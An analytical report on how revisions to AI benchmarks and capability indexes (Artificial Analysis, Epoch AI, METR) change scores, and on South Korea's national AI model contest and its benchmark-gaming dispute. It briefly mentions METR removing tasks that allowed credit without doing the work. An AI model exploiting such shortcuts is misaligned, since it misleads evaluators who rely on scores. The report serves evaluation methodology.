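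Adding score gains across two versions assumes that a point is worth the same on both. If the best score rose by 6 points on the old version before the switch and by 4 on the new one afterwards, the total gain is 10 points only under that assumption. Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 points in version 4.3.2 and by 12 in version 5, so for this pair one old point corresponded to four new ones.

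### Linking through shared models or questions

Linking puts scores from different versions on one scale, using models or questions that the versions share. Exam boards do something similar because they write new questions every year but want a grade to mean the same thing from one year to the next.

If some models have scores on both versions, the operator can find the conversion that best fits those scores and apply it to models that have only the old score. In the September figures, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sol lost an average of 13 points between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3. Applying that drop to Astra's old score would have put it at 48, in joint fourth place. When Artificial Analysis reran Astra, it scored 53, in joint first place.

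The link failed because it assumes that two models with the same old score would get the same new score. That is roughly true if both versions measure the same mix of abilities. The assumption fails for a model that is unusually good at whatever the operator has just added, which may be the model readers are asking about.

One model scored under both versions is enough to fix the zero point of a scale, but it takes at least two to fix the size of a point. Readers also need to know which model or group was given a fixed score. Artificial Analysis set human experts to 1000 on GDPval-AA in June and a DeepSeek model to 1600 in late September, so a GDPval-AA rating without a version number is close to useless.

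An operator can help readers compare scores across versions by keeping some old questions in the new version. Suppose an older model scored 70% on version 1 of a test and a newer model scored 45% on version 2. If both models got 60% of the shared questions right, they are probably about equally capable, and version 2 is harder.

Linking scores through shared questions assumes that those questions are as hard as they used to be. If the newer model's developer trained on them, the model might get 80% of them right but only 45% overall. Linking would then overestimate the difficulty of the remaining questions and give the model too much credit. Private questions reduce this risk, but the ones the operator keeps longest have had the most chances to leak.

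### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index links many benchmarks at once. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is similar to item response theory, a statistical approach from educational testing. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises from there. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above should score 88%. The curve is nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends, so a score of 98% gives little information about how far a model's ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty.

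A program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to fit the expected scores to the real ones as closely as possible. The scale is arbitrary, because the expected scores would stay the same if you added 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if you doubled them all and halved every slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Here is an invented example with three models and two benchmarks. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, and the old one has a difficulty of 140.

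| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | not run |
| Middle | 88% | 38% |
| Late | not run | 62% |

Early scored 50% on the old benchmark, so its ability is 140. Middle scored 88%, which puts it 20 points higher, at 160. Middle scored 38% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is about 5 points above Middle's ability, or 165. Late scored 62% on the new benchmark, so its ability is about 5 points above that difficulty, or 170. Late is therefore 30 points ahead of Early, although the two have no benchmark in common.

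In this example, the new benchmark's difficulty and Late's ability are estimates that depend on Middle's score on the old benchmark. Suppose Middle's training data had included some of the old benchmark's answers, and it had scored 95% there instead of 88%. Its estimated ability would be 169, the new benchmark's difficulty 174 and Late's ability 179. Late's estimate would be 9 points higher because of a leak that affected only Middle's score.

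The real index is much sturdier, because many models connect the benchmarks and each model needs results on at least four of them. Anthropic's own version of the index combines Epoch AI's public data with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, but few results connect the two sets. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with the public ones, even though the formula is the same.

The formula also sums up each model's ability in a single number. This is reasonable if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most things, but Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weights models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index would understate how far open-weights models trail closed ones.

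### Astra's score of 166, later 169

When Lee reported Astra's record in September, its score on the general index was 166. By 11 November, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, gave the score as 169, although OpenAI had not replaced the model in between.

Under Epoch AI's method, Astra's score could have risen for two reasons. Astra may have gained results on more benchmarks, which would change the estimate of its ability. Adding other models and benchmarks may also have changed the estimated difficulties, because the program refits everything each time. Epoch AI says that values may shift slightly "even for models whose data have not changed". We can't tell from the two totals how much each cause contributed. Most of the change came from the refit if Sol and Fable 5.1 also rose by about 3 points, and from Astra's own results if their scores stayed the same.

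Other scores had already changed that year. The June figures in this table come from the news site ProPakistani, and the early September figures come from a table by Epoch AI.

| Model | June | Early September, before Astra | Astra's launch | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 160 | 161.7 | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 162.5 | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 161.1 | 162 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 166 | 169 |

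GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 both rose by about a point and a half over the summer and stayed in the same order, which looks more like a shift in the scale than new results for one model. Leading models are especially sensitive to such shifts because the scale is fixed at 130 and 150, and scores above 150 are extrapolated. If a refit brings the two models that set those points closer together in raw ability, every score gap beyond them widens.

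Astra's 3-point revision is not alarming in itself, because it was about as large as the uncertainty Epoch AI was already reporting for Sol, a similar model whose 90% interval in early September ran from 158.7 to 164.4. But it can mislead people who compare scores from different dates. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, which was 8 points above Astra's September score but 5 points above its November score. At the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI had measured, an 8-point lead is about seven months of progress, while a 5-point lead is a little over four.

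Each time the operator of a linked scale adds data, it also revises the earlier scores, much as statistical agencies revise last year's economic growth figures. The revised scores are probably better estimates because they use more data, but scores can be safely compared only if they all come from the same fit.

### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis took a similar approach in October with its Progress Index v1, which tracks capability "over time on one continuous scale". It could then change the tests in its Intelligence Index freely, because that index no longer had to serve as a historical record.

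Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the new Progress Index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the firm's own evaluations. A model's place therefore depends on both its scores and the difficulty of its tests. A model evaluated only on the 2024 tests can share a scale with one evaluated only on the 2026 tests, provided enough other models were evaluated on overlapping sets of tests to link them. The firm plots each model's best-scoring effort setting. It also uses thresholds on the Progress Index to track how the cost of a given level of capability changes over time. A threshold of 50 on the Intelligence Index would not work for this, because a model can cross it when the tests change.

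Artificial Analysis describes the scale as one that "stays consistent over time", which could mean two conflicting things. If the firm refits the whole scale when it adds tests, old scores will change, as they do at Epoch AI. If it freezes the old scores, any errors in them will remain and carry over to new models' scores through the link. Most users would probably be better served by a refit with the earlier results archived.

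The Progress Index also can't compare models unless the firm's test results connect them. When the firm replaced many of its tests in September and October, the models it ran on both sets linked the old scores to the new ones. Older models that the firm didn't rerun can still be placed on the scale, but only through models that were run on some of the same tests. A fault in those shared tests, such as the errors the firm fixed in AA-LCR, could shift a whole generation of models relative to the next.

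### METR's Time Horizon 1.1

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, scores them in a more concrete unit, the time a human expert needs to complete a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half of the time. To estimate it, METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths, fits a logistic curve to its results, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. An hour means the same in every version, but the estimate still depends on which tasks METR uses.

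In January METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removed or altered tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to get credit without doing the work. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute.

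METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend. METR tested two models on the new tasks, using the old software, just before their developer withdrew them.

The table gives the horizons in minutes.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
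| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Early models scored lower in the new version and later ones scored higher, so progress looked faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon dropped from 165 days to 131, which raised the estimated yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. For models released since 2024, the doubling time dropped from 109 days to 89.

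METR points out that the new estimate of 131 days is inside the old estimate's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but explains that this interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks. The two versions share 155 tasks, though METR altered some of them, so one would expect a smaller change. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that improving the test is worth slightly changing what it measures.

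METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. But METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it used their old estimates in both trends. This assumes that those three models would have had the same horizons on the new tasks. The horizons of both versions of GPT-4 fell sharply on those tasks. If the three older models' horizons would have fallen too, the new trend starts too high and makes growth look slower than it was.

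METR handled its change of software, from Vivaria to Inspect, better than most operators. It ran several models in both programs on both the old and new tasks, so readers can separate the effect of the software from the effect of the tasks. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. On the new tasks, it had 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. The rise in o3's estimate therefore came from the new tasks, and if anything, Inspect lowered the estimate on the old ones.

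The new version soon ran short of difficult tasks. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the expanded suite "nearly saturated". On 3 March it corrected a mistake in the regularisation, a part of the curve fitting that discourages extreme estimates. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Version 1.1 was still current in August. Globaia was using it in November, with a doubling time of 129 days and a top horizon of roughly 17 hours, which is above the 16-hour limit.

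METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lets readers view either version and lists each update with its date. But in August, the page's questions and answers still gave GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours and 17 minutes, within a minute of the version 1.0 figure. The version 1.1 estimate from January was more than an hour longer.

### The rewritten launch article

Readers can compare versions only if they can find the earlier results and know which version produced them. Artificial Analysis made this harder when it overwrote its launch article on Astra.

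| | Text of 3 September | Text of 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Large gains in coding, similar to Sol on the Intelligence Index | Shares the lead with Fable 5.1 on both indexes |
| Intelligence Index | 61, level with Sol and 5 points below Fable 5.1 | 53, level with Fable 5.1 and 6 points above Sol |
| Coding Agent Index | 67, level with Fable 5 | 62, level with Fable 5.1 |
| Cost compared with Sol | Higher prices outweigh the savings in tokens | About 60% more per task, with savings in tokens offsetting part of the higher price |

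The September 9 text was clearly an edit of the first one. A long sentence about Astra's prices is identical in both, but the firm changed the whole assessment around it. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* preserves the original opening, in which the firm saw "distinct stories across our two flagship Indices", with a clear gain in coding and little change in general intelligence. Six days later, both indexes showed the same pattern, and Astra was a joint leader.

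The later text also includes Astra's results on AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench 4.0, which joined the index with version 4.3, but it doesn't give the index's version number. A reader would have to recognise those two tests, and know when the firm added them, to work out that the 53 could not be a launch-day score. The text has its new date but no notice that it replaced an earlier article.

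Updating the page made sense because most people who look up Astra want its current score, and a 61 would have been confusing beside a leaderboard that showed 53. But news reports from launch day linked to the page as evidence that Astra had tied with Sol. Readers who follow those links now find a 6-point lead and may conclude that the journalist made a mistake.

The original score of 61 can still be found, though mostly outside Artificial Analysis's own pages. It appears in news reports, such as the Korean article, and in stored copies of the launch article and the model page. The firm has since overwritten both pages, and the live model page now shows 57. The firm's version history covers changes to tests and weights thoroughly but lists no old scores. Version 4.3 does have its own page, so the score of 53 is easy to find with the right version attached.

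## Who relies on the scores and how revisions affect their trust

An outdated or disputed score matters more when a government uses it to allocate resources than when it can only mislead a news reader. In August 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT used the Intelligence Index to help decide which teams would stay in its programme to build a national AI model. The startup Motif Technologies had the highest index score of the four entrants, but the ministry eliminated it.

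### The South Korean contest

The programme began in 2025 with five teams. In January the ministry cut two of them, then changed its rules to admit another, and Motif won that place. The teams compete for computing power. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reported that the ministry would supply about 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors to the teams that survived the second round, up from about 768. The final two are due to be picked in a third round early in 2027, according to *모티프 이의신청 결과 통보 임박, 독파모 최종전 영향 줄까* ("Decision on Motif's objection imminent") (이, 2026).

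For the second round, the ministry commissioned Artificial Analysis to test the entrants, as 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* ("Upset in the global AI benchmark"). On version 4.1.1 of its index, Motif's model scored 47, Upstage's 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG AI Research's 31. The index was worth 25 points out of 100. The other 75 came from a benchmark run by a government agency, the NIA, and from panels of experts and users.

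On 18 August the ministry announced that Motif had been eliminated. Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung praised its technology but said it had done somewhat worse than the others on usability and applicability. The ministry released only the average scores and the gaps between the best and worst teams. Motif accepted the result but filed an objection nine days later, according to 유 (2026) in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'* ("Motif reverses itself nine days after accepting"). That evening the ministry published every team's scores, according to 장, 김 and 이 (2026) in *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수* ("Scores released after objection"). The last column below is estimated from the ministry's four-team averages and the index scores.

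| Part of the assessment | Maximum | Motif | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 25 | 11.9 | 8.6 |
| NIA benchmark (Korean and safety) | 15 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| Experts | 35 | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| Users | 25 | 14.1 | 18.8 |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 | 69.8 |

Motif ranked first on the index but last on every other measure. Its last place on the NIA benchmark lowered its score by only about half a point, and most of the points it lost came from users' evaluations.

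Motif complained that the ministry had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about 4 points. 이 (2026), in the newspaper column *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* ("Is Motif's objection valid?"), defended this as a sensible allowance for an uncertain measure. But the ministry apparently just gave a quarter of a point for each index point, which would turn a 16-point lead into 4. Motif's index score was 47.4 to one decimal place, and a quarter of that is 11.85, which rounds to the 11.9 that Motif received.

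Motif still had a reasonable complaint about the formula. The best model in the world scored 63 on the index in August, so nobody could have earned more than about 16 of the 25 points. If the ministry had given the best entrant all 25 and scaled the others in proportion, Motif would have finished about a point ahead of LG, and LG would have been eliminated. If it had scaled the scores to the world's best model instead, Motif would still have come last, by less than a point. The ministry said the teams had agreed to the criteria in advance.

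This kind of formula also makes a contest sensitive to revisions of the index. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 61 to 47 between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3. If the Korean models' scores had fallen in the same proportion, Motif's 4-point advantage over LG would have shrunk to about 3 points. The index would then have had less effect on the contest, even though the ministry had not changed the weight it gave the index.

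### The gaming accusations and Motif's answer

Motif's rivals had a different explanation for the 47. AfterQuery, an American company that finds a model's weak areas on benchmarks and sells data and training methods to improve them, had approached several entrants in July. *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변* ("Motif chief denies benchmaxxing"; 서, 2026) reported that the company then announced on LinkedIn that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif 3. AfterQuery also listed tests on which the model had done well, including two that were in the index at the time, τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

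Lim Jung-hwan, Motif's chief executive, answered that AfterQuery sells data for many kinds of agent task, and that a generally useful model must be able to do such tasks. Lim said that if the data raised the benchmark score by a point or two, that was because the model had become a better agent. Rival companies wanted Motif to publish its scores from before and after the collaboration.

Lim's answer is plausible, because training on varied tasks is a normal way to improve a model. Comparing Motif's scores before and after training on the AfterQuery data would be a good test of that answer, provided the comparison included similar tests outside the index. If the data had raised Motif's score on τ³-Banking but not on another customer service test, the gain would look narrow. The users' low marks are weaker evidence, since users were also judging the service around the model.

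Artificial Analysis looked for signs of gaming, and the ministry said the firm had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting (서, 2026, *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*, "Ministry considers changes to third round"). An industry source objected that the firm sees only a model's output, so it can't establish what the developer trained the model on. The objection is fair, because output can reveal a memorised answer but is much less likely to reveal months of training on similar tasks.

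Four days before the elimination, the firm had described its safeguards in an email to 김, reported in *독파모 '벤치맥싱' 논란에 AAII 입장* ("The index's operator responds to the benchmaxxing dispute", 2026). It said it was normal to use benchmarks to find and fix a model's weaknesses, but developers should not over-optimise for particular tests. It said it reviews answers, reasoning, logs and score distributions for anything unusual, and it promised to keep changing its tests, weights and grading so that developers could not target the index.

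The email gives some support to the firm's later account of the September revision, because it shows that the firm was already promising changes in mid-August, though without giving dates. The firm did not disclose whether it had ever caught a model overfitted to its tests, or whether it would remove the score, retest the model or warn readers if it did.

By 9 September Artificial Analysis had replaced both index tests that AfterQuery had advertised. Cameron denied that Motif's case had anything to do with the revision. A developer that had paid for help with those two tests would have benefited on the index for only a few weeks.

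Even a large gain on τ³-Banking from targeted training would not have lifted Motif to third place, which it missed by 3.2 points. The benchmark made up 14% of the index, so 20 extra points there would have added 2.8 points to the index score and 0.7 to the contest score.

### What Motif asked for and what it got

Motif said it wanted transparency and did not want to rejoin the contest. It also asked how the experts had reached their scores and whether the users had known which company made each model (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

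After the ministry published the scores, Motif began to question the choice of experts and their marking criteria. Rivals accused it of constantly changing its complaint. One rival told 장 and colleagues that naming the experts would disqualify them from future rounds, and that Korea has few experts to choose from. But another entrant agreed with Motif that outsiders could not tell how the ministry had picked the experts or what they had marked. The ten experts controlled 35 points, and Motif would have needed only 3.2 more points to tie with LG.

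On 10 September the ministry's agency rejected the objection. The document it sent reportedly gave no specific reasons (김, 2026, *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각*, "Motif's objection dismissed"), but the ministry promised to explain its decision separately.

By November, the question about users had led the ministry and the remaining teams to discuss hiding developers' names in the third round's user tests, as 김 (2026) reported in *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토* ("Blind tests under consideration"). Users could see those names in the second round. Millions of Koreans are customers of LG and SK Telecom, and few would have heard of Motif. That could have affected Motif's user score, although Upstage, also a startup, survived. The published results can't show how large any effect was.

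### The third round after Astra's 61

Critics of the index gained a new argument when Astra tied with its predecessor. On 7 September 서 wrote that if the index could not capture Astra's progress, the ministry would need to reconsider how it used the index in the third round. The article quoted Choi Byung-ho of Korea University, who warned against relying too heavily on benchmarks because they inevitably differ from real use.

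People were arguing for a change before Astra launched. 서 had published the same remark from Choi on 20 August, two weeks before the launch. At that time, two of the surviving companies talked of changing the weights, and one wanted benchmarks to count for less. The 7 September article was out of date when it appeared. Artificial Analysis had replaced version 4.1.1 three days earlier, so Korean readers were debating a result it had already abandoned.

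The proposals from academics and industry also came before the launch. On 1 September 서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게* ("What should the third round look like?"), collected several:

- Ahn Kwang-seob of Sejong University wanted several benchmarks that test different abilities, since a good model should do well on any of them.
- Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University, who also wrote the column defending the ministry, wanted outside indexes to count for no more than 20–30%, or to serve only as a pass mark.
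- Park Seung-hee, an executive at a Korean software company, wanted the ministry to record exactly which model version and system each user had tested.

Lee Seung-hyun's limit would not have changed the second round, where the index already had 25%. Park's suggestion is the most useful for dealing with revisions, because a ministry that records the index version with the score can at least tell later whether two rounds used the same test.

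The ministry planned to set a "moving target", with criteria that it would agree with the teams and adjust as AI changed, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"* ("Minister to review evaluation method"). The ministry would then face the same difficulty as Artificial Analysis. New criteria may fit current models better, but if the ministry chooses them after seeing the teams' results, the losing teams will suspect it of picking the winners. In the column, 이 criticised the second round on similar grounds, arguing that flexibility explained only afterwards can look like an abuse of discretion.

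### How companies use placings

Companies also use the index to advertise. In July, Motif announced that an early version of its model had scored 44, placing it joint third among open models and first among those from outside the United States and China. 서 (2026) reported the claim in *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입"* ("Motif enters top three for open models"). On the day the ministry eliminated Motif, it also pointed out that the model ranked tenth in the world, and Ryu cited the teams' progress as a sign that Korea was one of the three leading AI powers.

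A company can also cite a new version almost as soon as it is released. Artificial Analysis released version 5 on 27 October, and the next day Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which it had not yet released. Pearl reported that the second sentence of Google's announcement gave the model's first place on "the recently updated v5.0" and its score of 59.

Google named the version, which many companies leave out. But Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and a one-point gap could easily be noise. The version was new, so developers had had little time to train for its mix of tests, and the result was probably less exposed to gaming than one from an old version. But outsiders had had no time to look for faults in it, and by November the firm had moved to version 5.0.1.

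Because of announcements like this, developers care a lot about when an index is revised. If Artificial Analysis had released version 5 a week later, Google would have had to advertise its result from version 4.3.2, whatever that result was. An old rank can also stay in an advertisement after the index has changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro was fourth for only four days, but anyone who quoted that rank during those days was correct.

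### Reactions to the September revision

Developers who discussed version 4.2 online disagreed about whether Artificial Analysis should have released it. Some thought that the old index, which ranked Astra and Sol level, was plainly wrong and that the firm was right to fix it. They had found Astra much better than Sol, and other benchmarks showed the same. Others thought it was unscientific to change a measure until it matched what people expected. These views are compatible, and at least one person held both.

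Milder critics saw nothing improper in the new tests but said the firm should have introduced them before Fable 5.1 and Astra came out. Defenders replied that researchers always learn from odd results and improve their methods. One suggested that the firm could update on a fixed schedule to avoid the bias of correcting only bad results.

That suggestion would address the complaint about timing well, but it would do less about the choice of tests, because an operator with a fixed date can still pick tests whose results it already knows.

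Some people had more basic doubts. They asked why the firm published a confidence interval of less than ±1% without publishing the runs used to calculate it, or wrote that the rankings had never matched their own experience. Another person asked how to see the previous version.

These opinions come from people who chose to post, so they don't show how far the public trusts the index. Many of the posters also judged the revision by whether it ranked Astra where they thought it belonged. To measure trust, a researcher would need to ask the same buyers before and after a revision how much weight they give the score, and preferably check which models they then bought.

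Users' decisions are better evidence of trust than their posts, but someone can trust every version of an index and still find it useless for a particular purpose. Globaia stopped using the index only because it needed a longer history. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School had reached a similar view before the September revision. According to 이, Mollick considered the index useful for rough comparisons but unsuitable for trends, because its versions keep changing, and thought it unclear what a given gap between two scores meant.

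### Who pays the operators

Pearl pointed out that Artificial Analysis is a private firm, not a standards body or an academic institution. It sells custom benchmarking, according to the Korean column, and the ministry hired it to test the four entrants. Its investors include Andrew Ng. The firm has a reason not to upset a company it ranks if that company is also a customer. It also has a reason to keep its public ranking credible, since most customers will have heard of the firm through the ranking.

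The firm gets access to some models before the public does. For example, it had a score for Gemini 4 Carbon when Google had announced the model but not yet released it. Early access lets an operator publish on launch day, but it also gives developers some leverage, because they can refuse access next time. The operator could reduce concern about this leverage by stating whether the developer saw the score before publication and whether the developer could have blocked it.

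Cameron told 장 that the firm takes feedback on its methods from AI companies and its many users. The interview followed an LG event Cameron attended at the company's science park in Seoul, less than a month after LG's team had survived the contest. There is no sign that LG benefited, and its model had the lowest index score of the four. But an operator that regularly meets the companies it ranks should expect questions about what they discuss.

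Benchmark owners and people who dispute scores can also have conflicts of interest. FrontierCode belongs to a company that sells a coding agent, and the complaint about Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score came from an Anthropic employee. The Princeton team sensibly checked that claim for itself.

If the operator listed the ranked companies that had paid it in the past year, readers could check, for example, whether those companies' models tend to gain more from revisions than other models do. Some companies would object, especially if they had paid for tests of an unreleased model, but the operator could wait until after the launch to name them.

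### What outsiders can check

The table compares four leaderboards on how well a reader can check a revision.

| | Intelligence Index | Arena | METR's time horizons | CORE-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of changes | Version history of tests and weights | Dated changelog | Dated list of updates | Notice on the leaderboard, with a longer published account |
| Old scores | Not in the version history; Astra's launch article overwritten | Ranks with and without style control published in 2024 | Readers can view either version | Old and new scores both listed |
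| Older models | All regraded in August; only the newest re-scored for version 5 | One regression rates the models together | 14 of 33 re-estimated | Four Claude models rerun, one regraded by hand |
| Reasons for changes | Given for the main changes | Usually given, but not for Claude Fable 5's recalculation in July | Given, with the number of tasks affected | Given, with the effects of harness and grading separated |
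| Results that help outsiders check | Scores on individual tests for some models | Part of the votes | Several models run in both old and new software | Scores from both harnesses |

METR and the Princeton team make it easiest to see how a revision affected a particular model's results, though they also cover far fewer models. Artificial Analysis documents its weights well but does much less to preserve results.

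The easiest improvement would be an archive of old scores, which could be a small file listing every model's name, score and effort setting. With that archive, the person who wanted to see the previous version could have done so, and readers could still have checked the launch-day reports about Astra. The firm would need to label the archive so that nobody mistook an old score for a current one.

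By giving advance notice, the firm would have answered the complaint that it changed the index to fit expectations. It gave notice of version 5 but not of version 4.2. Notice is most useful when it includes the tests and weights. But developers could then train for any public tests on the list before the new version came out, and the old index would stay in use longer, even if it had saturated. With four weeks' notice for each version, the firm could not have released four versions in September.

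Readers who doubted the confidence interval needed the results of each run, task by task. The firm could publish these under code numbers, which would let anyone compare two models on the same tasks without seeing the private questions. But a developer whose servers had received the questions might match them to the codes and learn which ones its model had failed. The firm could avoid this by publishing only the spread of total scores across repeated runs, though readers could not then compare models task by task.

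Rerunning every older model would help people such as Globaia who want a long history of scores, but it costs far more. An operator with a limited budget could rerun a few models from each year, choosing them before seeing how the revision affects their scores.

None of this would settle an accusation like the one against Motif, because the disputed facts are in the developer's training data. It would help a little if Artificial Analysis published a policy stating what it counts as overfitting, what evidence it needs, and how it changes the score when it finds overfitting. Developers would then know the rules, but they would also know what the firm looks for, and some would dispute its findings.

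An outside reviewer could examine material that the operator can't publish, such as private questions, full logs and the dates when staff found each fault. The reviewer would need to be independent of the operator and the developers, and would probably want to be paid. Review takes time, so it would suit planned versions better than urgent repairs. The operator could publish these at once, mark the new scores as provisional, and have the reviewer check them afterwards.
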